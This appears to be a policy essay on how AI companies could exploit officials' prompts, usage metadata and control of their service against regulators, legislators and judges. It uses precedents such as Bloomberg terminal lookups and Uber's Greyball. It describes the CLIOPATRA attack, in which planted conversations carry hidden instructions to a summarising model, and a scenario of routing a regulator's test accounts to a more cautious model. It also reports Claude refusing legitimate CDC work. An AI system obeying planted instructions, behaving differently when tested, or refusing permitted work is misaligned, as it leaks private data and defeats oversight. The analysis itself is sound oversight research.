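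Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links one account with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user's instruction file named the senior officials who were to receive the results, which included profiles of journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament. In another case, a Chinese state security bureau used Claude to write an internal manual on AI in surveillance. Two Iranian units that shared no code or staff separately asked for help with the same problems in a central case-management system. Anthropic knew that both units had these problems, though perhaps neither unit knew about the other's. A provider that serves many agencies can make comparisons that the agencies often cannot.

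Anthropic also shares its findings with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate, and it found a Kenyan influence campaign through a tip from OpenAI. But its access ends when a user stops using its models. In Mali, a consultant built a surveillance platform with Claude, but the government ended up running the platform locally on other models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

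### Bloomberg's reporters and its terminals

The investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic read prompts as part of their job, which was to look for misuse. For about two decades, employees at Bloomberg, the financial data company, who had no such role could see records about clients, though these records contained almost no text.

Bloomberg rents terminals that supply market data, news and messaging. In 2013 it had more than 300,000 subscribers, who paid roughly $20,000 a year each and included banks, central banks and finance ministries. It also owned a news service that reported on these institutions. Since the 1990s its reporters had been able to look up when a subscriber last logged in and when the account was created. They could see information about the subscriber's help desk requests and how often the subscriber used broad categories of functions, but not which securities the subscriber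 had looked at.

The practice came out when a reporter, asking Goldman Sachs whether one of its partners in Hong Kong had left, mentioned that the partner had not logged in for some time. Goldman complained, and Bloomberg cut off reporters' access in April 2013. The New York Post broke the story in May. CNBC then reported that a former Bloomberg employee had described looking up usage information for Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Timothy Geithner, the former Treasury secretary. The Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the European Central Bank began asking what reporters had seen.

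Matthew Winkler, the editor-in-chief of Bloomberg News, apologised and called the error inexcusable. He also compared the function data to knowing how often someone uses Word or Excel. The comparison fairly describes how little each record contained, but a gap in one person's logins was enough to suggest a story. Bloomberg appointed an executive to oversee client data and commissioned outside reviews.

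Bloomberg had built access to clients' usage data into its reporters' tools. The clients had no way to detect the lookups, and they might not have learned of them if the reporter in Hong Kong had been more discreet. No comparable case involving an AI company and an overseer is publicly known, but the public did not know about Bloomberg's lookups for years either.

In other cases, employees have gone beyond what their company allowed. In December 2022 ByteDance, then the owner of TikTok, admitted that members of its internal audit team had obtained data, again mostly metadata, on two journalists who covered the company. To find out who was leaking to the press, the team members used the journalists' IP addresses to check whether the journalists had been near ByteDance employees. The search failed, and ByteDance dismissed four people. They had acted in the company's interest, but an insider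 may also serve someone else. OpenAI cites a US criminal case in which prosecutors accused Chinese officers of recruiting a security engineer at a Western communications company.

### Usage records without the text

Even under zero data retention, an AI provider that charges by the token has to count tokens, and one that sells licences has to know who uses them. For each request, a provider can normally record the account, the time, the model, the length of the prompt and answer, and any features the user switched on. Sales staff can use this metadata to see which customers might buy more, so it probably circulates more widely inside a company than prompts do.

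A single record reveals little, but several months of records can show that an agency's competition unit has opened ten new accounts, that its staff have begun to upload very long documents, or that they are working on Sundays.

### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic's Clio system, now called Anthropic Insights, produces something between metadata and text. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done, while leaving out private details. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and groups similar answers. Claude then writes a title and description for each group, and a final automated check removes descriptions that contain private information. Analysts see only the descriptions and the counts. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so a company could easily afford one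 every day.

The research version of Clio discards any group with too few accounts or too few conversations. Tamkin and colleagues count facts about a small organisation, such as a business with 15 employees, as private information. When they audited the results for 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. The study left out business customers, so it would not have included a public body that buys Claude under a Team, Enterprise or API contract.

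In the safety version, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic limits access to a small number of authorised people. Safety runs also cover part of the company's API traffic but exclude certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about US politics and voting, then grouped them with Clio and looked for misuse. Most of what it removed was campaign material that its rules forbid. Anthropic could use the same filter to collect conversations about AI regulation by changing the instruction, without building anything new. There is no public evidence that it has done this, and its published reasons for using Clio would not cover it.

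In 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR each use the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. The groups received only summaries, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). When a study turns up violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the summary data to its safety team, so research and enforcement are not fully separate.

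Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out the privacy standard for this programme. The harms it lists include the one an overseer would worry about, linking an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity. But the standard applies to data that Anthropic releases to outsiders and explicitly excludes the company's internal use of the tool.

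Minimum group sizes can also fail to hide a small category, because readers can work out its size by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. The system hides the high-frustration category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it helps to identify someone.

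An outsider may be able to defeat the minimums. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this in *CLIOPATRA* by running their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones. If the minimum is 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that resemble the target's, so that the target's own conversation completes the group. The planted texts also contain hidden instructions telling the summarising model to reveal the details. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, the researchers extracted the illness in up to 65% of cases, and they were almost never wrong when they did.

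Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because it publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant the texts. Annamalai and colleagues answer that the outside researchers, or people who know them, could know the period. The attack also succeeded less often as the number of conversations grew. For an official, the result is mainly a reason not to treat a minimum group size as a guarantee, and staff with access to the safety version would not need the attack anyway.

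### Traffic patterns on the network

People outside the provider can also learn something from chatbot traffic. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but adds only a fixed amount to its length, so an observer on the network sees a sequence of sizes and pauses. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether this sequence reveals the topic.

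The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and recorded the encrypted traffic. They trained software to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the size and timing of the data packets. For 17 of the 28 models, the software scored above 98% on a measure that reaches 100% only if it finds every target without a false alarm.

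Real traffic contains far fewer conversations on any one topic, so the researchers also estimated how well an observer would do with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target. They estimated that, for 17 models, the observer could still pick out 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. They based this projection on a much smaller test, which covered a single topic in clean conditions. Target conversations with Google's and Amazon's models were harder to identify than those with most other models.

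Providers can defend against the attack by adding random padding, sending several words at once or inserting fake packets. Each defence lowered the attack's score by only about 3.5 to 5 percentage points on the models in the main comparison. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes by October 2025, after the researchers had collected their data, while some other providers declined to do so. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the attack impractical for now.

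The observer in this study is an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi. The company that runs the model doesn't need the attack because it already has the text. The attack is more useful to a developer whose model runs on someone else's cloud, or to any other company with an interest in the case. Such a company would first need to be able to observe the regulator's network traffic.

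### A regulator's busy week

Suppose a regulator's legal team has 12 lawyers who together start about 200 conversations a week with a hosted chatbot. In the week before a deadline they start 600. Suppose also that the provider's summary system discards groups with fewer than 50 conversations or fewer than 20 accounts. (Anthropic's real minimums may differ.)

| Source of information | Does the increase show? |
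|---|---|
| Provider's billing and usage records | Yes, by account and hour |
| Research summaries, if the team has a business contract | No, where the study excludes business customers |
| Research summaries, if the lawyers use personal accounts | No, because 12 accounts are too few |
| Safety summaries without minimums | Possibly, if the run includes these accounts |
| Network traffic from the regulator's office | Yes, as a rise in volume |

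In the third row, the account minimum prevents the system from publishing the team's conversations as a separate group. The team's 600 conversations would easily pass a minimum of 50, so a system that counted only conversations could publish that group. If the lawyers' questions are common, the system may instead merge them into a larger group. An extra 400 conversations in a group of 10,000 is a rise of 4%, which nobody could trace to the regulator.

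None of these thresholds applies to the billing records. Zero data retention doesn't eliminate those records either, because the provider still has to count the requests. Padding disguises the size of each packet but doesn't hide that the office has tripled its requests.

When a regulator's usage rises before a deadline, how much the company learns depends on the deadline. If it is the public date for a court filing, the company already expects a busy week. If the regulator has privately chosen a day to open an investigation, the increase may be the first sign of it visible outside the agency, especially if the accounts belong to the lawyers who handle AI cases. The company could also be wrong, since a training course or an unrelated case would produce the same increase.

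A regulator can hide the increase by sending all its departments' prompts through one shared account. An extra 400 conversations would be less than 1% of a weekly total of 50,000. The provider could then no longer tell from the usage records which team was busy, though whoever runs the shared account could.

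## How knowledge of deliberations gives a company an advantage over its overseers

An AI provider that notices a week of unusually heavy use by a regulator gains from it only if the provider can act before the regulator announces its decision. Sometimes knowing when the decision will come is enough, and billing records may hint at the date. In other cases the provider would need to read the prompts.

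### Lobbying a legislature

Lobbying is easier before a legislator has made any promises. To time a campaign well, a company needs to know only that an office has started work on a subject and roughly how far it has got. A run of long uploads from one committee's accounts might be enough to show this. The company could then ask for a meeting in the week when an aide is choosing between versions of an audit bill, and get its own wording into the draft before rival groups have heard of it. The gain is usually modest, because committee calendars are public and lobbyists spend much of their time asking aides what they are working on, but it is larger when an office has told nobody about a bill.

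The company would need the prompt itself to learn which amendment a legislator would trade away. Suppose the audit bill requires outside audits and public reports on accidents, and the audits would cost the company far more. The aide asks a chatbot which requirement the sponsor could drop to win four undecided votes, and mentions that the sponsor cares mostly about the reports. A company that read this prompt could put all its effort into fighting the audits and wait, instead of fighting both requirements or offering to accept one if the other were dropped. The sponsor would eventually give up the audits and get nothing from the company in return.

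The same knowledge can also help a bill. If the prompt showed that the sponsor would rather let the bill fail than drop the audits, the company might stop trying to remove them and negotiate over who conducts them. Both sides could prefer that to a long fight.

### Settling with a regulator

A simple model with illustrative figures shows when this kind of knowledge hurts an overseer. A regulator is investigating an AI company and will accept any settlement at or above a private minimum. The company knows only that the minimum is between $20 million and $100 million, with every figure equally likely. If they don't settle, the company loses $100 million. The company makes one offer, which the regulator can only accept or refuse.

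If the regulator accepts an offer of p million, the company gains 100 − p compared with having no deal, and the regulator gains p minus its minimum. If the regulator refuses, neither gains anything. The regulator accepts whenever its minimum is no higher than p, which has a probability of (p − 20)/80. The company's average gain is therefore:

(100 − p) × (p − 20) / 80

The company's average gain is largest at p = 60, halfway between 20 and 100. The regulator accepts half the time, and the company gains 40 when it does, so the company's average gain is 20. When the regulator accepts, its minimum lies between 20 and 60 and averages 40, so the regulator gains an average of 20 in those cases and 10 overall.

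Now suppose the company learns which half of the range the minimum is in. If it is in the lower half, an offer of 60 is certain to succeed. A smaller offer would save money but fail too often to be worth it, so the company offers 60, as it would have without this knowledge. It gains 40 and the regulator gains 20 on average. If the minimum is in the upper half, the company's best offer is 80, which succeeds half the time. The company's average gain is 10 and the regulator's is 5. Averaged over both halves, the company gains 25 and the regulator 12.5.

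The leak has helped the regulator. If its minimum is below 60, it receives the same offer as before. If its minimum is higher, it would previously have refused 60 and both sides would have lost the deal, but now it receives an offer it may be able to accept.

Suppose the company knows which quarter the minimum is in. In the lower three quarters, it offers the top of the quarter (40, 60 or 80), and the regulator always accepts. The company gains 60, 40 or 20, and the regulator gains 10 on average in each. In the top quarter, the company offers 90 and the regulator accepts half the time, so the company gains 5 on average and the regulator gains 2.5. Across all four quarters, the company averages 31.25 and the regulator about 8.1. The regulator's loss comes from the lowest quarter, where it now gets 40 instead of 60.

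If the company knows the exact minimum, it offers that amount. Every negotiation ends in a deal, and the company keeps the whole gain, which averages 40.

| What the company knows | Its offer | Chance of a deal | Company's average gain | Regulator's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the range | 60 | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| Which half | 60 or 80 | 75% | 25 | 12.5 |
| Which quarter | 40, 60, 80 or 90 | 87.5% | 31.25 | 8.1 |
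| The exact minimum | The minimum | 100% | 40 | 0 |

A coarse leak therefore need not hurt the regulator, but with a precise one the regulator loses everything it could have gained from bargaining. Usage records would probably be coarse. They might show that the regulator has put many lawyers on the case, and the company could then guess that a low offer will fail. A prompt such as "Can we defend accepting 35 million?" would be precise.

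Real negotiations are less one-sided than this. A regulator can make counteroffers, or refuse an acceptable sum to deter other companies. The company's lawyers also start with some knowledge, such as the fines in earlier cases. If they can use it to place the figure in the right quarter of the range, learning the exact figure gains the company only another 8.75 million, but still costs the regulator its remaining 8.1 million.

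### Inspections and Uber's Greyball programme

A surprise inspection fails if the company knows when it will happen or who the inspector is. The City of Portland's auditor noted this about the city's checks on ride-hailing cars, in which inspectors pose as customers. A company or driver that recognises the inspector can behave differently for that ride.

Uber started its service in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without permits, and city inspectors ordered cars through its app to gather evidence. On 5 December one of them booked four rides in half an hour from a concert hall, and all four drivers cancelled. The city used the inspector's sworn account in its lawsuit against Uber. The reason for the cancellations became public only in March 2017, when *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide*, in The New York Times, reported that Uber had worked out which accounts belonged to officials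 and used a tool called Greyball to show them a false version of the app.

Uber's manager in a new city would draw a boundary around government offices on a digital map and watch for people who kept opening and closing the app there. Employees checked whether a user's payment card was tied to an institution such as a police credit union. When officials bought dozens of phones to create new accounts, Uber employees went to local electronics shops and looked up the device numbers of the cheapest models. Uber used about a dozen such signs, and if they left any doubt, employees searched social media. They then tagged the official's account with a short piece of code, and the app showed the official either cars that did not exist or no cars at all. If a driver picked up a tagged official by accident, Uber phoned the driver to end the ride.

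Greyball was part of a programme against users who broke Uber's terms of service. Employees told The New York Times that it grew partly out of safety measures, because taxi companies and workers had attacked Uber drivers in France, India and Kenya. Uber's engineers then realised the same methods would work on law enforcement, and they wrote a playbook for managers in more than a dozen countries. Uber's legal team approved the tool. At least 50 people at Uber knew about it, and four current and former employees described it to the newspaper and supplied documents.

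Uber first responded that the programme denied rides to people who violated its terms, including "opponents who collude with officials on secret 'stings'". Five days after the article, Uber's chief security officer announced a ban on using the tool against local regulators. Sullivan (2017), in *An update on "greyballing"*, added that the ban would take some time to enforce fully. The ban did not cover other uses, such as fraud prevention.

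The Portland Bureau of Transportation investigated Uber's use of Greyball. According to its *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), Uber admitted tagging 17 accounts, 16 of which the bureau identified as belonging to officials. Uber blocked 29 ride requests from three of the tagged users in two weeks, and the tags stayed in place until April 2015. To find out whether the practice had continued, the bureau compared inspections booked through the app with inspections at the airport, where officers could walk up to waiting cars. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to known inspectors, the cars booked through the app should have done better, but they did not. The bureau found no sign of Greyball after April 2015 but warned that it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative".

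Uber refused to give the city the playbook or the software (Willamette Week, *Uber Declined to Provide "Greyball" Playbook or Software*, 2017). The bureau also surveyed 60 other agencies. Of the 17 that replied, seven had suspected a ride-hailing company of such blocking and four said they had evidence of it. Philadelphia had discovered the blocking before the newspaper did. *Feds probe Uber's use of fake app to stymie city inspectors* (Krisher, 2017) describes a settlement from the previous December that required Uber to reinstate accounts linked to the city's inspectors.

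The consequences for Uber varied widely. Portland ended its inquiry without a penalty, according to Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities* (2017). Reuters' *Uber Is Under Investigation By the Justice Department* (2017) revealed that the US Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation, but it is unclear whether any charges over Greyball followed. The department's later non-prosecution agreement with Uber concerned a 2016 data breach. In September 2017 Transport for London refused Uber a licence, partly because of how the company had explained its use of Greyball. The High Court's *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court* (2019) also records the regulator's complaint that Uber had misled it about how bookings worked. A magistrate granted Uber a 15-month licence in June 2018.

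Greyball is the closest precedent for the worry about AI companies, because Uber used data from its own service against the officials who were policing it. It also shows how a company can extend a system for catching abusive users to regulators. AI companies also have good reasons to monitor for abuse, and there is no evidence that any of them has extended that monitoring to regulators. Unlike Portland's inspectors, most of their government users are paying customers, which gives AI companies a commercial reason for restraint that Uber lacked.

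An AI regulator could face the same trick if it tested a chatbot through ordinary accounts, for example by asking for help with a cyberattack. A developer that recognised the accounts could route them to a more cautious version of the model. The developer would have to guess which accounts were the regulator's, as Uber did, unless the regulator's staff had used the company's own chatbot to plan the test.

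### Judges who use a litigant's product

Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, treats AI as a "thought partner". The ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that in cases with technical issues, she asks it to suggest questions for the litigants based on their briefs. She considers some of the suggestions junk but finds that assessing them helps her think. She also warns judges not to upload confidential documents.

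This is harmless when the AI company has no stake in the case. If a judge did the same with Claude in a copyright suit brought by authors against Anthropic, the prompts could give Anthropic a preview of the hearing. Just by learning which point troubled the judge, Anthropic's lawyers could decide to spend their limited time on it or to settle. Suppose both sides think the authors have an even chance of winning $100 million. A settlement of $55 million would look generous to the authors. If the company learned from the judge's prompts that it was going to lose, settling for $55 million would save it $45 million at the authors' expense.

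An AI company could easily have a case before a judge who uses its product. In the Northwestern survey of federal judges, 28.6% had used ChatGPT in their judicial work, so a suit against OpenAI assigned at random to one of the respondents would have had a better than one-in-four chance of reaching a ChatGPT user. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* reports that, in the same survey, 39.8% of judges said others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and 16.7% said others used it to review documents. Two federal judges have had to explain faulty rulings prepared with AI in their chambers. PYMNTS reports that an intern had used ChatGPT without approval in one case and a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help draft the order in the other. Nothing suggests that either company had an interest in the ruling.

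Judges generally may not discuss a pending case with one side in the other's absence (ex parte communication). The National Center for State Courts' *AI & the courts* suggests AI output could fall under this rule, because it may introduce information the parties never saw. In *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, Dixon, Goddard and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern and say local rules may require judges to disclose their use of AI. Both documents apply the rule to what the judge learns from the tool. When the tool belongs to a litigant, the rule also matters because the litigant may learn something from the judge through it.

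Whether a prompt counts as communicating with the company is an open question. The text is on the company's computers, and its safety staff may read it, but perhaps nobody ever will. Few people would say that a judge who stores a draft in Microsoft's cloud is talking to Microsoft. Canon 3 of the California Rules of Court contains a useful test, although it was written for people. It allows one-sided contact on matters such as scheduling if the judge reasonably believes that no party will gain a "procedural or tactical advantage". A judge could apply this test to a prompt by asking whether anyone on the litigant's side could read it before the ruling.

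Recusal, where a judge withdraws from a case, is a poor remedy. US federal law requires it when someone might reasonably question the judge's impartiality, but if using a company's product were enough, it would be hard to find a judge for any case against Google or Microsoft. Sachar (2025) reminded Nevada judges that they also have a duty to hear their assigned cases unless the rules require recusal. Claims of bias more often concern money or family. London taxi drivers challenged Uber's 2018 licence, alleging bias through the magistrate's husband, and lost (Local Government Lawyer, *London cabbies fail in High Court challenge*). Recusal would at least make the leaked doubts less valuable, since a different judge would decide the case.

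No judge appears to have stepped aside over the use of a litigant's AI product. In February 2026 Judge Trina Thompson withdrew from a copyright suit against Anthropic, Meta and other AI companies. The Daily Journal's *Judge recuses in authors' copyright suit against AI companies* (2026) reports that the order gave no reason except that she found herself disqualified, so we can't count her withdrawal as an example of a recusal over AI use.

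Judicial guidance says little about this problem. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board, the National Center for State Courts, and Dixon and colleagues do not discuss what to do when the vendor is a party. The Pennsylvania board's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires judges to understand the technology and recommends that they track its use in chambers. It also tells them that these tools continuously learn from what users enter, but that statement is about training, not about who can read the stored copies. Judge Howard of the District of Columbia's appeals court came closer in *Ross*, writing that judges and staff should understand "what data the AI tool collects" and what happens to it, as quoted in the Daily Journal's *The invisible co-judge*.

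Courts could handle much of this without new ethics rules. A guide for judges published in August 2026 recommends that chambers keep a list of approved tools, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge's Guide to Generative AI and LLMs*. A judge assigned a suit against OpenAI could take ChatGPT off the list for that case, along with any legal research product that sends text to OpenAI. If the chambers had tracked its AI use, as Pennsylvania recommends, the judge could also check what staff had already typed into those tools.

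### Threatening an individual

A company could in theory blackmail an official with the prompts that official wrote. It would need to link an account to a named person and find something that person wanted to hide, such as a medical question typed on a work account or a judge's request that the chatbot decide a case. It could then demand a softer report or a delayed vote in exchange for silence.

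Blackmail is probably the least likely way for a company to use what it knows. An explicit threat is a crime and gives the victim evidence. A company could instead pass the material to a journalist, but the leak might be traced to the few people with access. A rogue employee, or an outsider who had stolen the records, therefore seems a more plausible blackmailer than the company's management. Officials may still worry about blackmail by the company.

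### Would a company take the risk?

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) warns that AI companies could use their position as suppliers to governments to evade oversight and influence policy. OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports show in detail how those companies read some officials' prompts, but they contain no case of a developer using an overseer's prompts to gain an advantage over that overseer. The documented precedents, such as Greyball and the Bloomberg reporters' lookups, come from other industries.

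Legal liability is one reason to expect restraint. A company that read a judge's draft in its own case would face severe consequences if caught, and its lawyers would know it. The law may be less clear when the company uses only metadata, or when a regulator's prompt turns up in a routine safety review. Legal specialists told The New York Times that they were unsure whether Uber's Greyball program, which the company's legal team had approved, was illegal, although one said it might amount to obstruction of justice or break a federal computer crime law.

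Loss of customers is probably the stronger deterrent. AI companies sell to banks and law firms, which would have good reason to leave a provider caught reading a client's prompts for its own benefit. In the settlement model, learning the exact minimum raises the company's average gain by $20 million. If exposure would cost it $10 billion in lost business, the lookup is worth the risk only when the chance of exposure is below 0.2%. But if the information would save the company $1 billion, perhaps by helping it defeat a bill, the threshold rises to 10%. The deterrent therefore weakens as the company's stake in the overseer's decision grows. It may also fail to deter an employee who wants to win a case and doesn't bear the company's losses.

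Staff may also leak. Greyball became public because four insiders talked, but that was more than two years after Uber used it in Portland. Greyball was also a large programme, with managers on five continents. A single lookup before a hearing might involve only two or three people, all with reasons to keep quiet.

Companies already lawfully learn a great deal about what legislators are thinking, which is perhaps the best objection to the claim that seeing officials' prompts would give them an advantage. Their lobbyists meet aides, exchange drafts and hear who is undecided, so prompts might add very little when a company is timing a campaign. But lobbyists hear mostly what officials choose to tell them, and officials who are bargaining choose carefully. The objection is weaker still for regulators, who don't tell a company the lowest settlement they would accept, and it doesn't apply to judges,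 whom nobody may lobby about a pending case.

AI companies and their backers also spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that opposes strict state laws on AI, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours AI regulation. This spending shows how much AI policy matters to them. A fund that knew which legislators were privately wavering could spend its money more effectively. However, a company that can influence lawmakers legally has less need to risk a scandal by reading their prompts.

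### Officials who suspect someone is reading

Officials may become less candid even if nobody at the company ever reads their prompts. Suppose a Commission lawyer is preparing a case against OpenAI and could save half an hour by asking ChatGPT where the case is weakest. If the lawyer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that OpenAI's legal team will see the question, and that this could make the Commission lose the case, saving half an hour is not worth the risk. The lawyer doesn't ask, or asks something vaguer and gets a vaguer answer.

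The effect would be concentrated in cases about AI companies. An official working on farm subsidies has no reason to fear OpenAI's interest and can use the tool fully. Officials investigating an AI company would work more slowly or check their arguments less thoroughly than the company's lawyers, which gives the company an advantage even if it has kept every promise about the officials' data. The company may find it hard to reassure them, for the reason the Portland bureau gave about proving a negative. Suspicion can also spread to companies that have done nothing wrong. After Greyball became public, Portland also investigated Uber's rival Lyft, although nobody had accused it of anything.

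The size of the effect depends on what officials believe, and many may not think about it at all. The congressional staff who told the Post that they did not know their chamber's rules were evidently not censoring themselves much. Among those who do worry, some will call a colleague instead, which takes longer but keeps the question inside the institution. Others may switch to a personal account so that the question can't be linked to their office. They would then lose the protections in the office's contract, and the text of the prompt might still reveal where they work.

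## How control of the service gives a company influence over government users

An AI company can influence government users without reading their prompts, because it controls the service. Keeping sensitive questions out of prompts therefore does not protect an official from this influence. The company can decide which tasks the model refuses, shape its answers, and change or withdraw the service. AI companies routinely do these things for ordinary reasons, such as safety and cost, so an official may find it hard to tell when an action also serves the company's interest in a bill or an investigation.

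### Refusing tasks

Anthropic limits what people can do with Claude in several ways, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Claude is trained to decline some requests. In the commercial version, separate software looks for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy, but the policy itself does not block prohibited uses.

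Refusals are most likely to affect officials whose legitimate work looks like misuse. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even careless, but the agency still depended on a company to let it use the tool for its work.

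The European Commission lawyer investigating how AI agents hacked other organisations could have the same problem. If Claude refuses to explain the attack code, the investigation of Anthropic slows, even though nobody at Anthropic made a decision about it. At least the lawyer can see the refusal, and can complain or try another company's model.

### Changing or withdrawing the service

The provider of a hosted service can replace the model overnight because it runs on the provider's own computers. An official using the service sees the same chat window and may notice only that the answers have become longer or worse. The provider can also raise the price, remove a feature, suspend an account or leave a country, as far as the contract and the law allow.

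AI companies have linked their presence in a market to its laws before. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. A few days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Few European officials relied on ChatGPT at the time, so a withdrawal would mainly have affected consumers and businesses. If a parliament's staff used the product to write briefings, its members would also have to consider how they would do their own work without it.

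Withdrawing the service costs the company revenue and draws attention, so it is a poor way to apply pressure in small disputes. But the company may not need to threaten this, because legislators can work out what losing the service would mean.

### What it costs to switch

How much any of this matters depends on how easily the office can move to another provider. Suppose a committee's chatbot saves its staff 1,000 hours of work a year, and the best rival would save 900. Moving would take 400 hours, once, for security checks, training and rebuilding saved work. The provider then makes the service worse, so that it saves d fewer hours a year. Over T years, the committee is better off staying as long as:

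T × (1,000 − d) ≥ T × 900 − 400

This simplifies to d ≤ 100 + 400/T. A committee that plans one year ahead will put up with a loss of up to 500 hours a year before it leaves. If it plans four years ahead, the limit is 200 hours. If switching took only 40 hours, the one-year limit would fall from 500 to 140.

Providers probably have the most influence over offices with short deadlines. A legislative aide with three weeks to finish the audit bill will put up with a lot from a provider before switching, because switching would disrupt the work immediately and help only after the vote.

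When a model refuses a question, the difficulty of switching providers determines whether the official tries another model or drops the question. It also determines how much work stops when a provider withdraws. If a company shapes its model's answers, an office with only one approved chatbot has nothing to compare them with. Offices can make switching easier by keeping a second provider approved and in occasional use, as the Senate does by offering Copilot alongside either Gemini or ChatGPT.

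### The limits in Anthropic's Pentagon contracts

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) is the best-documented fight over this kind of control. The Pentagon is mainly Anthropic's customer, not its regulator, but the dispute shows what each side can do to the other when they disagree about a supplier's terms.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That July, Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans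 and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can choose and attack a target by itself.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. According to Lin's order, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

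Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He said that power belonged to the president and the American people, not to technology executives. His concern had some basis. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to a restriction, but only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask for them. Anthropic could see this offer as flexible, but it would have required a commander to ask a company for permission during an operation.

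### The question about the Maduro raid

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Two people with knowledge of the operation told Axios that the military had used Claude during it, though Axios could not establish for what purpose. A senior administration official said that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, and that the Pentagon took the question as a sign that the company might disapprove. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with the Pentagon. It also denied discussing them with Palantir, a Pentagon software supplier that uses Claude in its products, beyond routine technical matters (Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*).

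The later court documents do not settle what happened. Michael said in a sworn statement that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had made a comment to a software vendor questioning the use of Claude. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic itself submitted press reports to the appeals court that said the company had raised concerns with Palantir.

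Lin noted that the government's records did not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, thought the use was wrong, or had some other concern. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use. No one disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection.

If the official's account is right, a question alone alarmed the Pentagon. A supplier can have an innocent reason to ask how a customer uses its product, such as checking that it works, but during a military operation the customer may take the question as a warning that the supplier could refuse service next time. A regulator might react similarly if its AI provider asked why its lawyers had started uploading so many documents.

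### The ultimatum and the designation

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

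The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

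Some agencies could drop Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The health department told its staff to work out what depended on Claude and what could replace it. Removing the model from other companies' products was harder. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for removal, and trade associations told Lin's court that their members might have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. But one Anthropic partner moved its work for the US Food and Drug Administration to a rival model.

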